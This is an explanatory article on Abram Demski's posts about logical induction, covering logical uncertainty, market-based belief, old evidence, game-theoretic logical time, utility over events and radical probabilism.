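# Abram Demski's sequence on the consequences of logical induction

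## The logical induction result and Demski's first account of it, 2016 to 2018

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign good probabilities to logical and mathematical statements. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the theory of advanced AI, published it in September 2016. Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, later wrote a series of posts on the theory's implications for explanation, games, preferences and belief revision. The posts appeared between 2018 and 2025 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, and Demski collected them as *Implications of Logical Induction*.

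### Bayesian updating and its demand for omniscience

The theory repairs a gap in the Bayesian account of belief. On that account a reasoner gives every proposition a probability and, on observing E, replaces the probability of each hypothesis H with its probability conditional on E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose H starts with probability 0.2, and E has probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false. Then P(E) is 0.42, and a Bayesian update on E raises the probability of H to 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43.

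A common defence of the rules of probability uses the Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. An agent who assigns probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. The agent spends $1.20 and gets back $1.00 whatever the weather. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such arguments to support standard probability theory.

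Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. No observation would settle it, but thinking alone can reduce it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, imagine a computer whose program we know but whose output we cannot predict. We might not know the input, because it depends on a coin toss we did not see. Or we might know the input but not have had time to work out what the program does with it, and this second case is logical uncertainty. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, opens by asking for the 10^100th digit of π. Someone with no way to calculate it would sensibly give each of the ten digits a probability of 10%.

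Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer. If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Suppose the digit is 7. Any statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, and a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same rule applies to P versus NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. A Bayesian who accepts the usual axioms must already give "P and NP differ" probability 1 if the axioms prove it and probability 0 if they refute it. The Bayesian may answer 0.95, as a mathematician might today, only if the axioms leave the question undecided.

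Dutch books illustrate the demand. A bookie who holds a proof can pay the agent 95 cents for a share that is certain to pay a dollar. Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that the bookie needs only one logical fact the agent lacks, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe. Eells, and Ian Hacking before him, asked for a weaker standard that a limited reasoner could meet, and Garrabrant and colleagues based their theory on this idea.

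### The criterion

Their weaker standard limits the bookies. It takes the form of a market that opens once a day and runs for ever.

A deductive process outputs a growing list of theorems. By day n, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell at the posted price, so the price serves as a probability. A trader is a strategy that takes the day and the history of prices and returns orders to buy or sell. The criterion covers only efficiently computable traders, those whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

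The definition of exploitation needs more care, because many shares may never pay out. On day n, take every assignment of true and false to sentences that agrees, by the rules of propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. Value the trader's cash and shares under each assignment. In symbols, if Tᵢ is the trade on day i, Dₙ the list of theorems on day n and W an assignment, the values form the set

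{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ }

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited to some fixed sum but its possible gains are unlimited. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. LessWrong's entry on *Logical Induction*, which Demski last edited in 2020, describes good beliefs as those "which are computationally difficult to win bets against."

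For example, suppose one new sentence a day is priced at $0.50, and 90% of the sentences turn out to be true. A trader who buys one share of each pays $0.50 and receives $0.90 on average, for a gain of $0.40 a share. That comes to $40 after 100 sentences and $400 after 1,000.

Whether that amounts to exploitation depends on whether the trader's possible losses are limited. Suppose exactly nine sentences in each successive block of ten are true, and the deductive process settles each one before the trader buys the next. The trader then stands to be at most $1 down, which happens on the second day if the first sentence has turned out false and the second is still open. After that, the gains outgrow the possible losses. If proofs came more and more slowly, however, unsettled shares would accumulate, each adding 50 cents of possible loss, and the total would have no limit. To avoid this, the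 traders in the paper's proofs let old bets settle before placing new ones.

With such a trader in the market, the price cannot stay at 0.50. At 0.90 a buyer gains nothing on average, and above 0.90 a seller profits. The price therefore ends up near 0.90, unless some efficient trader can tell in advance which 10% of the sentences are false. The same reasoning explains the 10% probability for each possible value of a distant digit of π.

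A trader can also profit from sentences that will never be proved. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with two unprovable sentences, at least one of which is provably true. Ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process outputs the theorem that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least $10 under every remaining truth assignment. Such prices are inconsistent, and the profit counts under the definition even though none of the shares ever pays out.

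The criterion also implies that the market can come to trust some claims well before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, and the program takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. The claim that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on a particular input n can be proved only by running the program, which may not finish until long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of the nth claim on day n nevertheless tends to 1. If it kept falling short, a trader could keep buying the claims cheaply and wait for them to be proved. They compare this to G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

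The five researchers collected seventeen properties from the literature that good reasoning under logical uncertainty should have. They designed their method for two, computability and resistance to efficient bookies, and ten others followed, including convergence, calibration and a form of self-trust. The fact that these ten followed is the main evidence that the criterion captures something important. However, most of these results hold only in the limit, so they are little guide to how good the prices are on any given day.

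### How the algorithm sets prices

The paper's central theorem is that computable logical inductors exist, and it is proved by giving an algorithm that constructs one. The algorithm must set prices while accounting for how traders will react to those same prices, which could be impossible if traders were unrestricted. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 0.50. A trader that buys it below 0.50 and sells it at 0.50 or above would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every order to vary continuously with the prices, so that between a price at which such a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

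To find that price, the algorithm uses a map that adds to each price p the number of shares the trader would buy at p, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that the map leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, if the trader trades at all, it buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. For example, if a trader orders 0.9 − p shares at price p, where a negative order is a sale, the fixed point is 0.9.

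With several traders, the algorithm adds up their orders and then works in the same way. If one trader orders 2(0.9 − p) shares and another orders 0.6 − p, the orders cancel at p = 0.8, where the first buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2. The price is a compromise, closer to the view of the trader who bets more heavily.

The full algorithm runs through a list of all efficiently computable traders and takes more of them into account each day. It holds each to a budget, so that one trader's losses cannot outweigh another's gains, and combines them into a single "supertrader". If the supertrader cannot exploit the prices, no trader on the list can. Each day's work is finite because an approximate fixed point is good enough, but the search is far too slow to use. "Logical Induction" calls the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also does not decide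 what is worth thinking about, which any real reasoner with limited time would have to do.

### Why MIRI wanted the theory

The algorithm is impractical, but it could still serve MIRI's purpose. In *Logical induction*, a 2016 talk in San Francisco, Andrew Critch, one of the five authors, presented the work in the context of MIRI's wish to reason about highly advanced AI systems before they exist and to develop models of their safety and control. Such a system would be part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. The study of agents in this position is called embedded agency. A textbook Bayesian agent holds complete hypotheses about the world and sees all their consequences at once, which an embedded agent is too small to do. An embedded agent's world includes its own future computations and those of equally capable agents, and its uncertainty about what those computations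 will output is largely logical.

In a 2012 paper, Demski gave a computable way of assigning sentences probabilities that become consistent in the limit. The 2016 logical induction paper takes part of its framework from that work and adds a method whose probabilities become reasonable early, before proofs are found.

Demski wrote the sequence to explain the theory and make some of its consequences intuitive. A second aim, which he calls more speculative, is to use the theory to question basic principles of probability and decision theory. In April 2025 the sequence had twelve posts, from *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (February 2018) to *Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence* (2025).

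### A new technical explanation

That first post revises *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky used Bayesian probability to separate real explanations from vague ones. A technical explanation concentrates its probability on particular outcomes and so rules others out. A theory that gave a probability of 0.9 to what happened scores nine times as high as one that spread its probability evenly over ten outcomes. Yudkowsky warned that not all Bayesian researchers accepted his reasoning.

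Demski keeps the Bayesian update as a special case and the emphasis on definite predictions, but has to drop the assumption of logical omniscience. Any computable probability distribution gets an infinitely bad Bayesian score on the question of which sentences follow from which, yet one can always improve it by checking more of its consequences for consistency. This changes beliefs without any new observation, so a reasoner seems to need one kind of update for evidence and another for thought, both of which logical induction handles with a single market.

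The market also changes what a hypothesis is. A Bayesian hypothesis is a complete probability distribution over all events, fixed from the start, and anyone can score it against the evidence. A trader is a way of shifting beliefs as thinking goes on. It may bet on only a few sentences, and its bets may depend on current prices. This makes a trader hard to score after the fact, because nobody can say exactly what it predicted. The market therefore credits a trader only for moving a price in the right direction before others do.

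Demski illustrates this with the prime number theorem, which describes how rare primes are among large numbers. For example, about one number in 230 near 10^100 is prime, so the theorem implies a price of about 0.0043 for "this number is prime". If the market price is 0.01, a trader who knows the theorem can sell and gain about 0.0057 a share. Once the price reaches 0.0043, the trader can gain nothing more from the theorem. After other traders notice that large even numbers are never prime, the price becomes 0 for even numbers and about 0.0087 for odd ones, and a trader who keeps pushing every price towards 0.0043 will lose money.

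Mathematical work makes more sense in these terms than in Bayesian ones. The Catalan numbers (1, 2, 5, 14, 42, …) count, among other things, the ways to arrange n pairs of brackets correctly. Mathematicians look for patterns in such sequences and test them on further terms, much as scientists do with data. For a Bayesian there is nothing left to learn, because the definition already fixes every term. But counting the arrangements for n = 20 one by one means going through 6,564,120,420 of them, while the formula (2n)!/(n!(n+1)!) gives the number at once. In the market, a trader who has the formula can bet correctly long before the count is finished, and the trader's profit measures what the formula adds.

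One reader objected in the comments that a market only compares estimates that somebody must first produce. The reader suggested a more direct method, using the share of similar statements that have proved true. Logical inductors do arrive at such frequencies when nothing better is available, as with the digits of π. But the direct method needs someone to choose which statements count as similar. The market has an advantage here because traders with rival groupings can bet against one another.

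### Predictions in advance, and what counts as understanding

Yudkowsky treated recording predictions in advance as a remedy for a human weakness, which is that people who already know an outcome persuade themselves that their theory implied it. An ideal Bayesian doesn't need this remedy, because each hypothesis fixes its predictions from the start. The traders of a logical inductor are more like humans in this respect, because their predictions change over time and the only evidence of what they predicted is what they bought and when.

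Demski then asks which theories can do without this safeguard, and connects the question to what some LessWrong writers call a "gears-level" model, one whose inner workings a person can see. Someone who follows a Great Master whose every prediction comes true has excellent reason to trust the Master but understands nothing. Logical omniscience would not provide the understanding, since an ideal Bayesian could also come to trust the Master through a hypothesis that merely rules out disagreement between the Master and the facts. Demski first suggests that the follower's model is not well defined, because only the Master can say what it predicts. By contrast, anyone who knows a little combinatorics will calculate that five tosses of a fair coin give exactly three heads with probability 10/32, and knowing the outcome does not change that calculation.

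Well-defined predictions are not quite enough for understanding. The Master might publish a long book of Doctrines that anyone can apply and that always give the right answer, like tables of numbers that a physicist has worked out from modern equations and sent back to the Middle Ages. The followers still could not reconstruct a lost page from the others. So Demski compares understanding to knowing a proof, at two levels. One should be able to derive the predictions from the model, and also to see how the model follows from more basic principles. A trained neural network does well on the first count and poorly on the second, because someone who knew all the principles behind it would still train a different network from a different random start. Demski treats both as matters of degree and offers no formal measure of either, so this part of the post is much further from the mathematics than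 Yudkowsky's scoring rule was.

### Old evidence

The post's main unsolved difficulty is the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew long before general relativity that Mercury's orbit turns slowly in a way Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein's theory explained it, physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But if the evidence E is already certain, P(E) and P(E | H) are both 1, and Bayes' formula gives P(H | E) = P(H), so E adds no support for the hypothesis H. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), Clark Glymour raised the problem in 1980 and Daniel Garber named it. Solving it is the last of the seventeen properties in the 2016 paper, which leaves open whether its method has this property.

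A Bayesian can reply that real reasoners only approximate an ideal, such as Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and its fit to the data. On this view, a scientist who thinks of a new hypothesis should give it the score it would have had if it had been considered from the start, including credit for old evidence. Demski finds the situation worse for logical induction, a more rigorous account of how a limited reasoner approximates an ideal it cannot compute. The price of a known fact is already $1, so nobody can profit by buying it, and a new theory gets no credit for explaining it.

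This strictness has some merit. It guards against people like the friend in Demski's example, who claims after every move in the stock market to have seen it coming and has a plausible story ready. It also means that the price of H need not fall when a reasoner discovers that H made a known fact improbable. If every such discovery counted against H, someone could drive its price down just by choosing the order in which to prove things. Still, Demski did not think learning from old evidence should be ruled out altogether.

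Demski credits Sam Eisenstat with a partial solution, in which traders bet on a method instead of a theory. A trader can bet in advance that a specific method of generating hypotheses will produce one that fits the old facts. If it does, the trader earns money and can bet it on the new hypothesis's next predictions. The trader doesn't need to be able to run the method. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, for example, but a trader can bet that its probabilities will look good in hindsight, and if such bets pay, prices will move towards what it would endorse. This favours methods that someone can specify beforehand and check afterwards, which Demski takes as a hint of why explicit reasoning deserves extra trust. The idea is informal, and Demski states no theorem about how quickly a market would come to work this way. A theory would also still get no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit if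 nobody had bet on the method that produced it.

The 2018 post's goal of a new account of explanation was too ambitious for one post, and Demski's later comments support this view. At the start of *Radical Probabilism*, in August 2020, Demski granted that the 2018 post had been a speculative sketch of what such an account might look like, and doubted that it had changed many readers' minds.

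## Games, learning and preferences, 2018 to mid-2020

### Logical time

*In Logical Time, All Games Are Iterated Games* (2018), the second post in *Implications of Logical Induction*, moves from beliefs about mathematics to beliefs about other agents, whose choices are also the outputs of computations. Demski uses logical time to think about such cases. This is an informal ordering in which a computation comes later than the computations it takes into account.

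Suppose a chess player considers moving a bishop, imagines how the game would continue, sees a loss within a few moves and leaves the bishop where it is. The real game depends on the outcome of the imagined one, so it is later in logical time.

Demski's other example is Parfit's Hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver will give a traveller stranded in the desert a lift only in return for payment on arrival. Once in town, the traveller has no selfish reason to pay. In Demski's version, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces. Ekman can tell whether the traveller will pay because he has met many people whose minds work similarly. A logical fact about how expressions are related to behaviour connects all these minds, and it comes before both Ekman's judgement and the traveller's choice in logical time.

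A commenter who had helped to coin the term continued the story. Ekman has caught the traveller lying, and the traveller wants a second chance. Repeating the promise is useless, because the traveller has just lied. The traveller has to show that they have changed by thinking through how the lie ends and learning from it, and that more thinking during the drive won't change their mind again. This would be easy if both parties ordered computations the same way, but the commenter saw no guarantee that agents would have a reason to do so.

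An agent that predicts another is trying to be later in logical time, and two agents that predict each other are competing to be last. Being last can be a disadvantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who foresees that the other will go straight can only swerve, so it is better to be the driver whose choice the other has to take into account. Standard game theory avoids this competition by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. In Demski's terms, each player is then later than the other, and Demski leaves open whether such a loop makes sense.

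### One-shot games as iterated games

The title's claim is easiest to see in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single game, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. But in repeated play, a player can use tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

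Demski argues that a reasoner never faces a truly one-shot game. It forecasts the outcome from similar problems small enough to work through, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. Those smaller games act as earlier rounds. A reasoner can cooperate if the other player cooperated in them, and two reasoners who both do this can cooperate in a game they play only once.

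Repeating the game creates its own difficulty. According to the folk theorem, if players care enough about later rounds, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than they could secure alone. With the payoffs above, each player can secure 1 point by always defecting, so an average of 1.01 points each is as stable as an average of 3. Demski explains the difficulty with a point from Yoav Shoham and colleagues, that learning and teaching are hard to separate in repeated games. Tit-for-tat earns its points partly by training the other player, and nobody has a good account of how to learn and teach at the same time.

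One reader proposed letting agents learn the one-shot game by playing it repeatedly without remembering earlier rounds. Demski replied that the learning process still depends on those rounds. In chicken, for example, it could test whether going straight teaches the other player to swerve, which is a repeated-game strategy. Repeating the repeated game doesn't help either, because that only makes a longer repeated game.

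### Agents that choose with a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues offered a theory of belief but not of decision-making. The obvious extension is logical induction decision theory (LIDT), in which an agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its utility conditional on each available action, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

Such agents bear on a puzzle about mutual prediction. Suppose logical time is the order in which a theorem prover finds its proofs, shortest first. A predictor with stronger axioms may have a short proof of what an agent will do, which puts the prediction early in the order. The agent, with weaker axioms, concludes that it can't affect the prediction because the prediction came first, although agents who act as if they controlled the prediction do better. In logical induction the distinction between stronger axioms and longer computation mostly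 disappears, because an inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. Inductors early in their run can also forecast much more powerful agents by studying what similar agents do. These forecasts can always fail, so the later agent's actual choice still adds a little information.

Demski reports that LIDT agents playing one another converge, more or less, to correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' choices may depend on a shared signal, and no player gains by departing from the action the signal assigns. A traffic light is the usual example, and one would help two drivers in a game of chicken. But the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, since no signal can make cooperation the better reply. LIDT agents consider only the utility of the current decision and ignore its effect on the other games from which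 their opponents learn. As a result, they do worse even on that decision, getting 1 point each where tit-for-tat players could get 3. So the theory that prompted the idea of logical time does not yet produce agents that benefit from it.

LIDT also has trouble when no other player is involved. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent that can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. With some logical inductors, the agent keeps taking the $5. Suppose the price of "the agent takes the $10" is 0.001 and the price of "the agent takes the $10 and ends up with nothing" is 0.0009. By these prices, conditional on taking the $10, the agent has a 90% chance of nothing and an expected gain of $1, so it takes the $5. Because it never takes the $10, it never finds out that it was wrong. A trader who bets against this mistake gains less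 than a tenth of a cent a share, and the gain shrinks as both prices fall towards 0.

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns agents that would do better to ignore something they have calculated. Suppose a reliable predictor asks for $100 because a distant digit of π is odd. If the digit had been even, the predictor would have given $10,000 to any agent it expected to pay in the odd case. Before anyone calculates the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. An agent that knows the digit is odd expects paying only to lose it $100. It could go back to the prices it held before it knew, but those prices wouldn't reflect anything else it has worked out since.

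### Whether advanced agents use logic

In his 2019 post *Do Sufficiently Advanced Agents Use Logic?*, Demski defended the underlying idea that agents learn from hypothetical cases. The post continued a discussion with Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents. Kosoy had said that an agent can judge its hypotheses by how well they predict what it perceives, so it doesn't need to judge them by their logical consequences as well.

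Demski replied that the same reasoning would make prediction unnecessary. An agent that wants reward could learn from reward alone, by trying strategies and keeping those that work, as "model-free" reinforcement learning does. Yet prediction seems to be a large part of intelligence, because an agent can learn a lot by watching before it acts. Prediction is a different task from earning reward, but it gives plenty of feedback and improves the agent's thinking. Demski suggested that reasoning about imagined cases does the same, though it is one step further from earning reward. A person who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by playing through positions mentally, limited by thinking time rather than the number of real games.

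Kosoy preferred to start from what an agent should achieve and leave its inner workings open. The usual standard is a regret bound, a proven limit on how much reward an agent loses compared with the best strategy available. Kosoy's own algorithms for meeting such bounds make predictions, and the proofs show why the predictions help. Kosoy knew of no comparable result for logic.

Kosoy sketched "Turing reinforcement learning" to show how an agent might benefit from thinking ahead without formal logic. The agent has a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. Suppose a short but slow program describes part of the agent's environment. Because the program is short, the agent can identify it from a few observations, but can't run it fast enough to act on the results. A fast program gives the same outputs, but is so long that finding it from observation alone would take a huge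 amount of data. In its spare time the agent can compare the two programs and discover that they agree. It then has a description that is both correct and fast enough to use. Kosoy thought this could become a theorem, with one requirement for physical observations and another for mathematical ones, but called the idea half-baked and had not worked out the details.

Demski agreed that this would capture part of the idea. Demski thought the remaining disagreement was that Kosoy had a fairly settled notion of regret and wanted algorithms that achieve it, while Demski was still looking for the right notion. Demski had learned from logical induction what it means to make a good mathematical conjecture, whether or not it helped anyone earn more reward. Kosoy rejected this description and claimed to be working on both the notion of regret and the algorithms. Kosoy also said that logical induction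 had encouraged a move towards hypotheses that describe only part of the world, but that logic was not the important part.

They also differed over who chooses the examples an agent learns from. Demski had once devised a decision theory that picks whichever strategy has done best on average so far. It can handle the predictor with the digit of π, because the record shows how often such predictors pay out. But somebody has to choose which past problems belong in the record, and the theory's answers depend heavily on that choice. Demski therefore adopted Jack Gallagher's criterion that theorists may analyse a decision problem as one of a sequence, but the agent must find the relevant comparisons without being told the sequence. Kosoy objected that an agent with no training sequence could never learn even the rules of chess. Demski answered that the agent would have a training sequence, long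 enough to learn the rules but too short to learn good play from experience.

### Programs that stop at a random step

During the exchange Kosoy described a game that makes Demski's claim about one-shot games precise. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code. The programs run side by side and must have an answer ready at every step. After each step the run continues with probability δ and otherwise stops, and the programs' current answers become the players' moves. The game is scored only once, although the programs react to each other throughout the run.

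A program can play tit-for-tat here by showing "cooperate" at first, simulating the other program and then copying its answer one step later. Two such programs always cooperate, so each player gets 3. Against tit-for-tat, a program that always defects gets 5 if the run stops at the first step and 1 otherwise. A program that alternates, starting with defection, gets 5 and 0 in turn. Their expected payoffs are:

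Always defect: 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ

Alternate: 5(1 − δ)(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = 5/(1 + δ)

Permanent defection does no better than cooperation once δ is at least 1/2, but alternation beats cooperation until δ reaches 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, permanent defection yields 2.6 and alternation 3.125. Because tit-for-tat reacts only to the last answer, one of permanent cooperation, permanent defection or alternation is always a best reply to it. Tit-for-tat is therefore a best reply to itself when δ is at least 2/3, so that the programs run for at least three steps on average.

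Two programs that always defect are also best replies to each other for any value of δ, so the folk theorem's difficulty remains. Kosoy suggested limiting the programs' memory and using a stricter definition of equilibrium, but did not prove that either would select cooperation.

Formal logic can produce cooperation in a similar setting. A later LessWrong post, *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate and otherwise defects. Two programs that each had to finish simulating the other before answering would never answer, but two FairBots find the proof and cooperate. This counts somewhat against Kosoy's view that agents who prove theorems about each other are poorly motivated. But the result depends on how the program is written. A program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will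 defect sounds more generous, yet two copies of it defect. Both outcomes are self-fulfilling, so the programmer has to choose which one the program looks for.

### Utility without complete worlds

All these games take the players' payoffs as given. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski asks what it means for an agent to have preferences, and argues against a view Demski calls reductive utility. This view makes three assumptions. The first is that beliefs are about complete physical states of the universe, or "worlds". The second is that preferences are a function U that gives each world a number. The third is that U is computable, meaning that some program, given a world and a margin of error, prints a number within that margin of the world's utility and stops.

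Each assumption has some appeal. If physics describes everything there is, everything an agent cares about must depend on the physical facts, so an agent that values beauty needs a function that can find beauty in an arrangement of quarks. And it is hard to see how an agent could use a function it can't compute. Ben Pace, who reviewed the post for LessWrong, had himself held the view Demski was criticizing when the post appeared.

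Computability is more restrictive than it looks, because it forces a utility function to be continuous. A world can be written as an infinite string of 0s and 1s, one for each basic fact. A program that computes a world's utility to within ε stops after reading finitely many of these bits, so it prints the same number for every world that begins with them. The utilities of all those worlds therefore lie within 2ε of one another, and facts far enough along the string make almost no difference.

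Some simple preferences fail this test. Suppose an agent gets +10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. The string 0001000… describes a world in which it presses on the fourth day. Given the string of all 0s and a margin of 1, the program has to print a number near −10 and stop, perhaps after reading a million digits. It would then print the same number for a world in which the agent first presses the button on day 1,000,001, where the right answer is +10, so no program can compute this utility function.

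Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework gives probability and desirability directly to events, such as "it rains tomorrow", which can be joined with "and", "or" and "not". A world would be an event so detailed that nothing could be added to it, and the framework doesn't require any such events to exist. It does require desirabilities to average correctly. If A and B can't both happen, then

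U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

For example, if A has probability 0.1 and desirability 8, and B has probability 0.3 and desirability 2, then "A or B" has desirability 1.4/0.4, or 3.5. The reductive view derives such averages from the utilities of worlds, whereas the Jeffrey-Bolker framework doesn't need to derive them from anything more basic.

The button is now manageable. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to never pressing it and 2^−(t+1) to first pressing it on day t, so that day 1 has probability 1/4, day 2 has 1/8 and so on. After n days without a press, the probability that it will ever press is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), and its expected utility is

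10 × [2/(2ⁿ + 1) − 1]

This is 0 at the start, −3.33 after one day and −6 after two. The agent can calculate each value without examining an endless string. It would also press the button immediately, since pressing is worth 10 for certain.

### Kosoy's review, and delay without end

Kosoy later reviewed the post and was not persuaded. Kosoy agreed that defining preferences over physical states is a problem, because an agent would have to redefine them whenever its theory of physics changed, but argued that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework only hints at a solution. In Kosoy's view, a complete solution would specify the language of the events and how observations change desirability, and would prove that the resulting agent behaves well. Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses the problem and keeps utility functions, though it also has awkward features.

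Kosoy also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility, and argued that the button example works only because its probabilities are convenient. Suppose instead that coin tosses choose a random computer program at the start, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can calculate the probability of a press on a given day by running programs for that long. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, Ω, and no program can compute it. The agent therefore can't compute its expected utility, 20Ω − 10. If the programs that have halted so far have a total probability of 0.3, the agent knows that its expected utility is at least −4, but it has no general way to find out how much higher the true value is.

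Demski has argued that a theory should allow uncomputable preferences, since human values may be whatever people would settle on after unlimited reflection. Reflection can approach such an endpoint even if no program can calculate it. This is a reason to want such a theory, but it doesn't answer Kosoy's question of how often an agent could act on uncomputable preferences.

In the comments Demski conceded that the post had combined three separate points. The first two are that beliefs and utilities can each apply directly to events, without worlds. The third is that uncomputable utility, which seems strange as a function of worlds, is more natural if an agent only needs consistent expectations about events. Demski had set these against a single opposing view as "a false dichotomy for illustration", partly in response to a colleague who had said similar things in 2019. Kosoy's counterexample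 mainly affects the third point, since one can accept events as the basis of belief and preference and still require utility to be computable.

The version Demski favours replaces the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms with logical induction. The market prices expected utility like any other quantity, and expected utility may change in any way that efficient traders can't exploit. This handles the simple button, since an agent with any doubt about its future conduct presses at once, but it doesn't handle cases where waiting has a real benefit. Suppose pressing now is worth 5, pressing after a certain program halts is worth 10, and never pressing is worth −10. An agent that gives the program a 0.8 chance of halting values waiting at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 or more, so it waits. If the program never halts but no proof of this exists, the price can stay at 0.8, because no trader who bets against halting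 ever wins for certain. The agent then waits forever, while always expecting to stop.

The system's beliefs are consistent throughout. Demski compares them to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number and which the usual axioms of arithmetic can't rule out. People who built such a system might still object strongly to its behaviour, and Demski counts this as a problem for AI alignment. He leaves open what feedback would correct it.

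### Choosing without the ideal

Demski's next post, *What Does It Mean to Apply Decision Theory?* (July 2020), is about agents that can't carry out the calculations an ideal theory requires. LessWrong lists it on its *Bounded Rationality* page, which describes the subject's aim as explaining why a way of choosing is the best a limited agent can do, rather than cataloguing its mistakes.

Demski later helped develop a formal theory of this kind, published as *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). It covers agents that face a long series of decisions without logical omniscience. Hypotheses recommend actions and promise rewards, much as traders in a logical inductor bet on sentences. In this theory, a rational agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follows those whose recommendations earn the promised rewards. Such an agent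 learns, for example, to value a bet on distant digits of π at its average payoff. The paper also proves a folk theorem for games between these agents, which implies that they can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma but will not necessarily do so.

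## The case against Bayesian updating as the only rational change of belief, August 2020

An agent with limited computing time often changes its mind by thinking longer, without observing anything new. In *Radical Probabilism*, published on 18 August 2020, Demski argues that such changes can be rational even when Bayes' rule does not produce them. The post grew out of a short online talk in June 2020. It uses very little of the machinery of logical induction and relies instead on the work of Richard Jeffrey, co-author of the Jeffrey-Bolker framework. Jeffrey had reached similar conclusions decades earlier without considering limits on computation.

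### Five assumptions

Jeffrey's name for the standard view was dogmatic probabilism. It holds that every rational change of belief is a Bayesian update, and Demski divides it into five assumptions:

1. A rational agent has a sequence of beliefs over time, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on.
2. At any one time, those beliefs obey the laws of probability.
3. Only observations, meaning propositions that the agent learns, give it reason to change its beliefs (empiricism).
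4. The agent gives each observation probability 1 (dogmatism of perception).
5. Observing A leaves all probabilities conditional on A unchanged (rigidity).

The last two imply Bayes' rule. Once A has probability 1, the new probability of B equals its new probability conditional on A, which by rigidity equals its old probability conditional on A. Empiricism is the further assumption that beliefs never change in any other way.

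Jeffrey kept the first two assumptions and dropped the other three. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he said of a definition that requires Bayesians to update by conditioning, "on that usage I'm no Bayesian." Demski still counts Jeffrey's view as Bayesian because it treats probabilities as an agent's own degrees of belief. Logical induction also relaxes the second assumption, since its prices obey the laws of probability only approximately at any time.

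### What the bookie has to know

Philosophers have a Dutch book argument for Bayesian updating. Suppose an agent gives E probability 0.5 and gives H probability 0.6 conditional on E, but plans to lower H's probability to 0.4 if E turns out to be true. A bookie who knows this sells the agent two tickets. The first costs 60 cents and pays $1 if H is true, with a refund if E is false. The second costs 10 cents and pays 20 cents if E is true. If E is false, the agent gets the refund on the first ticket and loses the 10 cents it paid for the second. If E is true, the agent gains 10 cents on the second ticket but loses 20 cents by selling the first back for 40, so it loses 10 cents either way.

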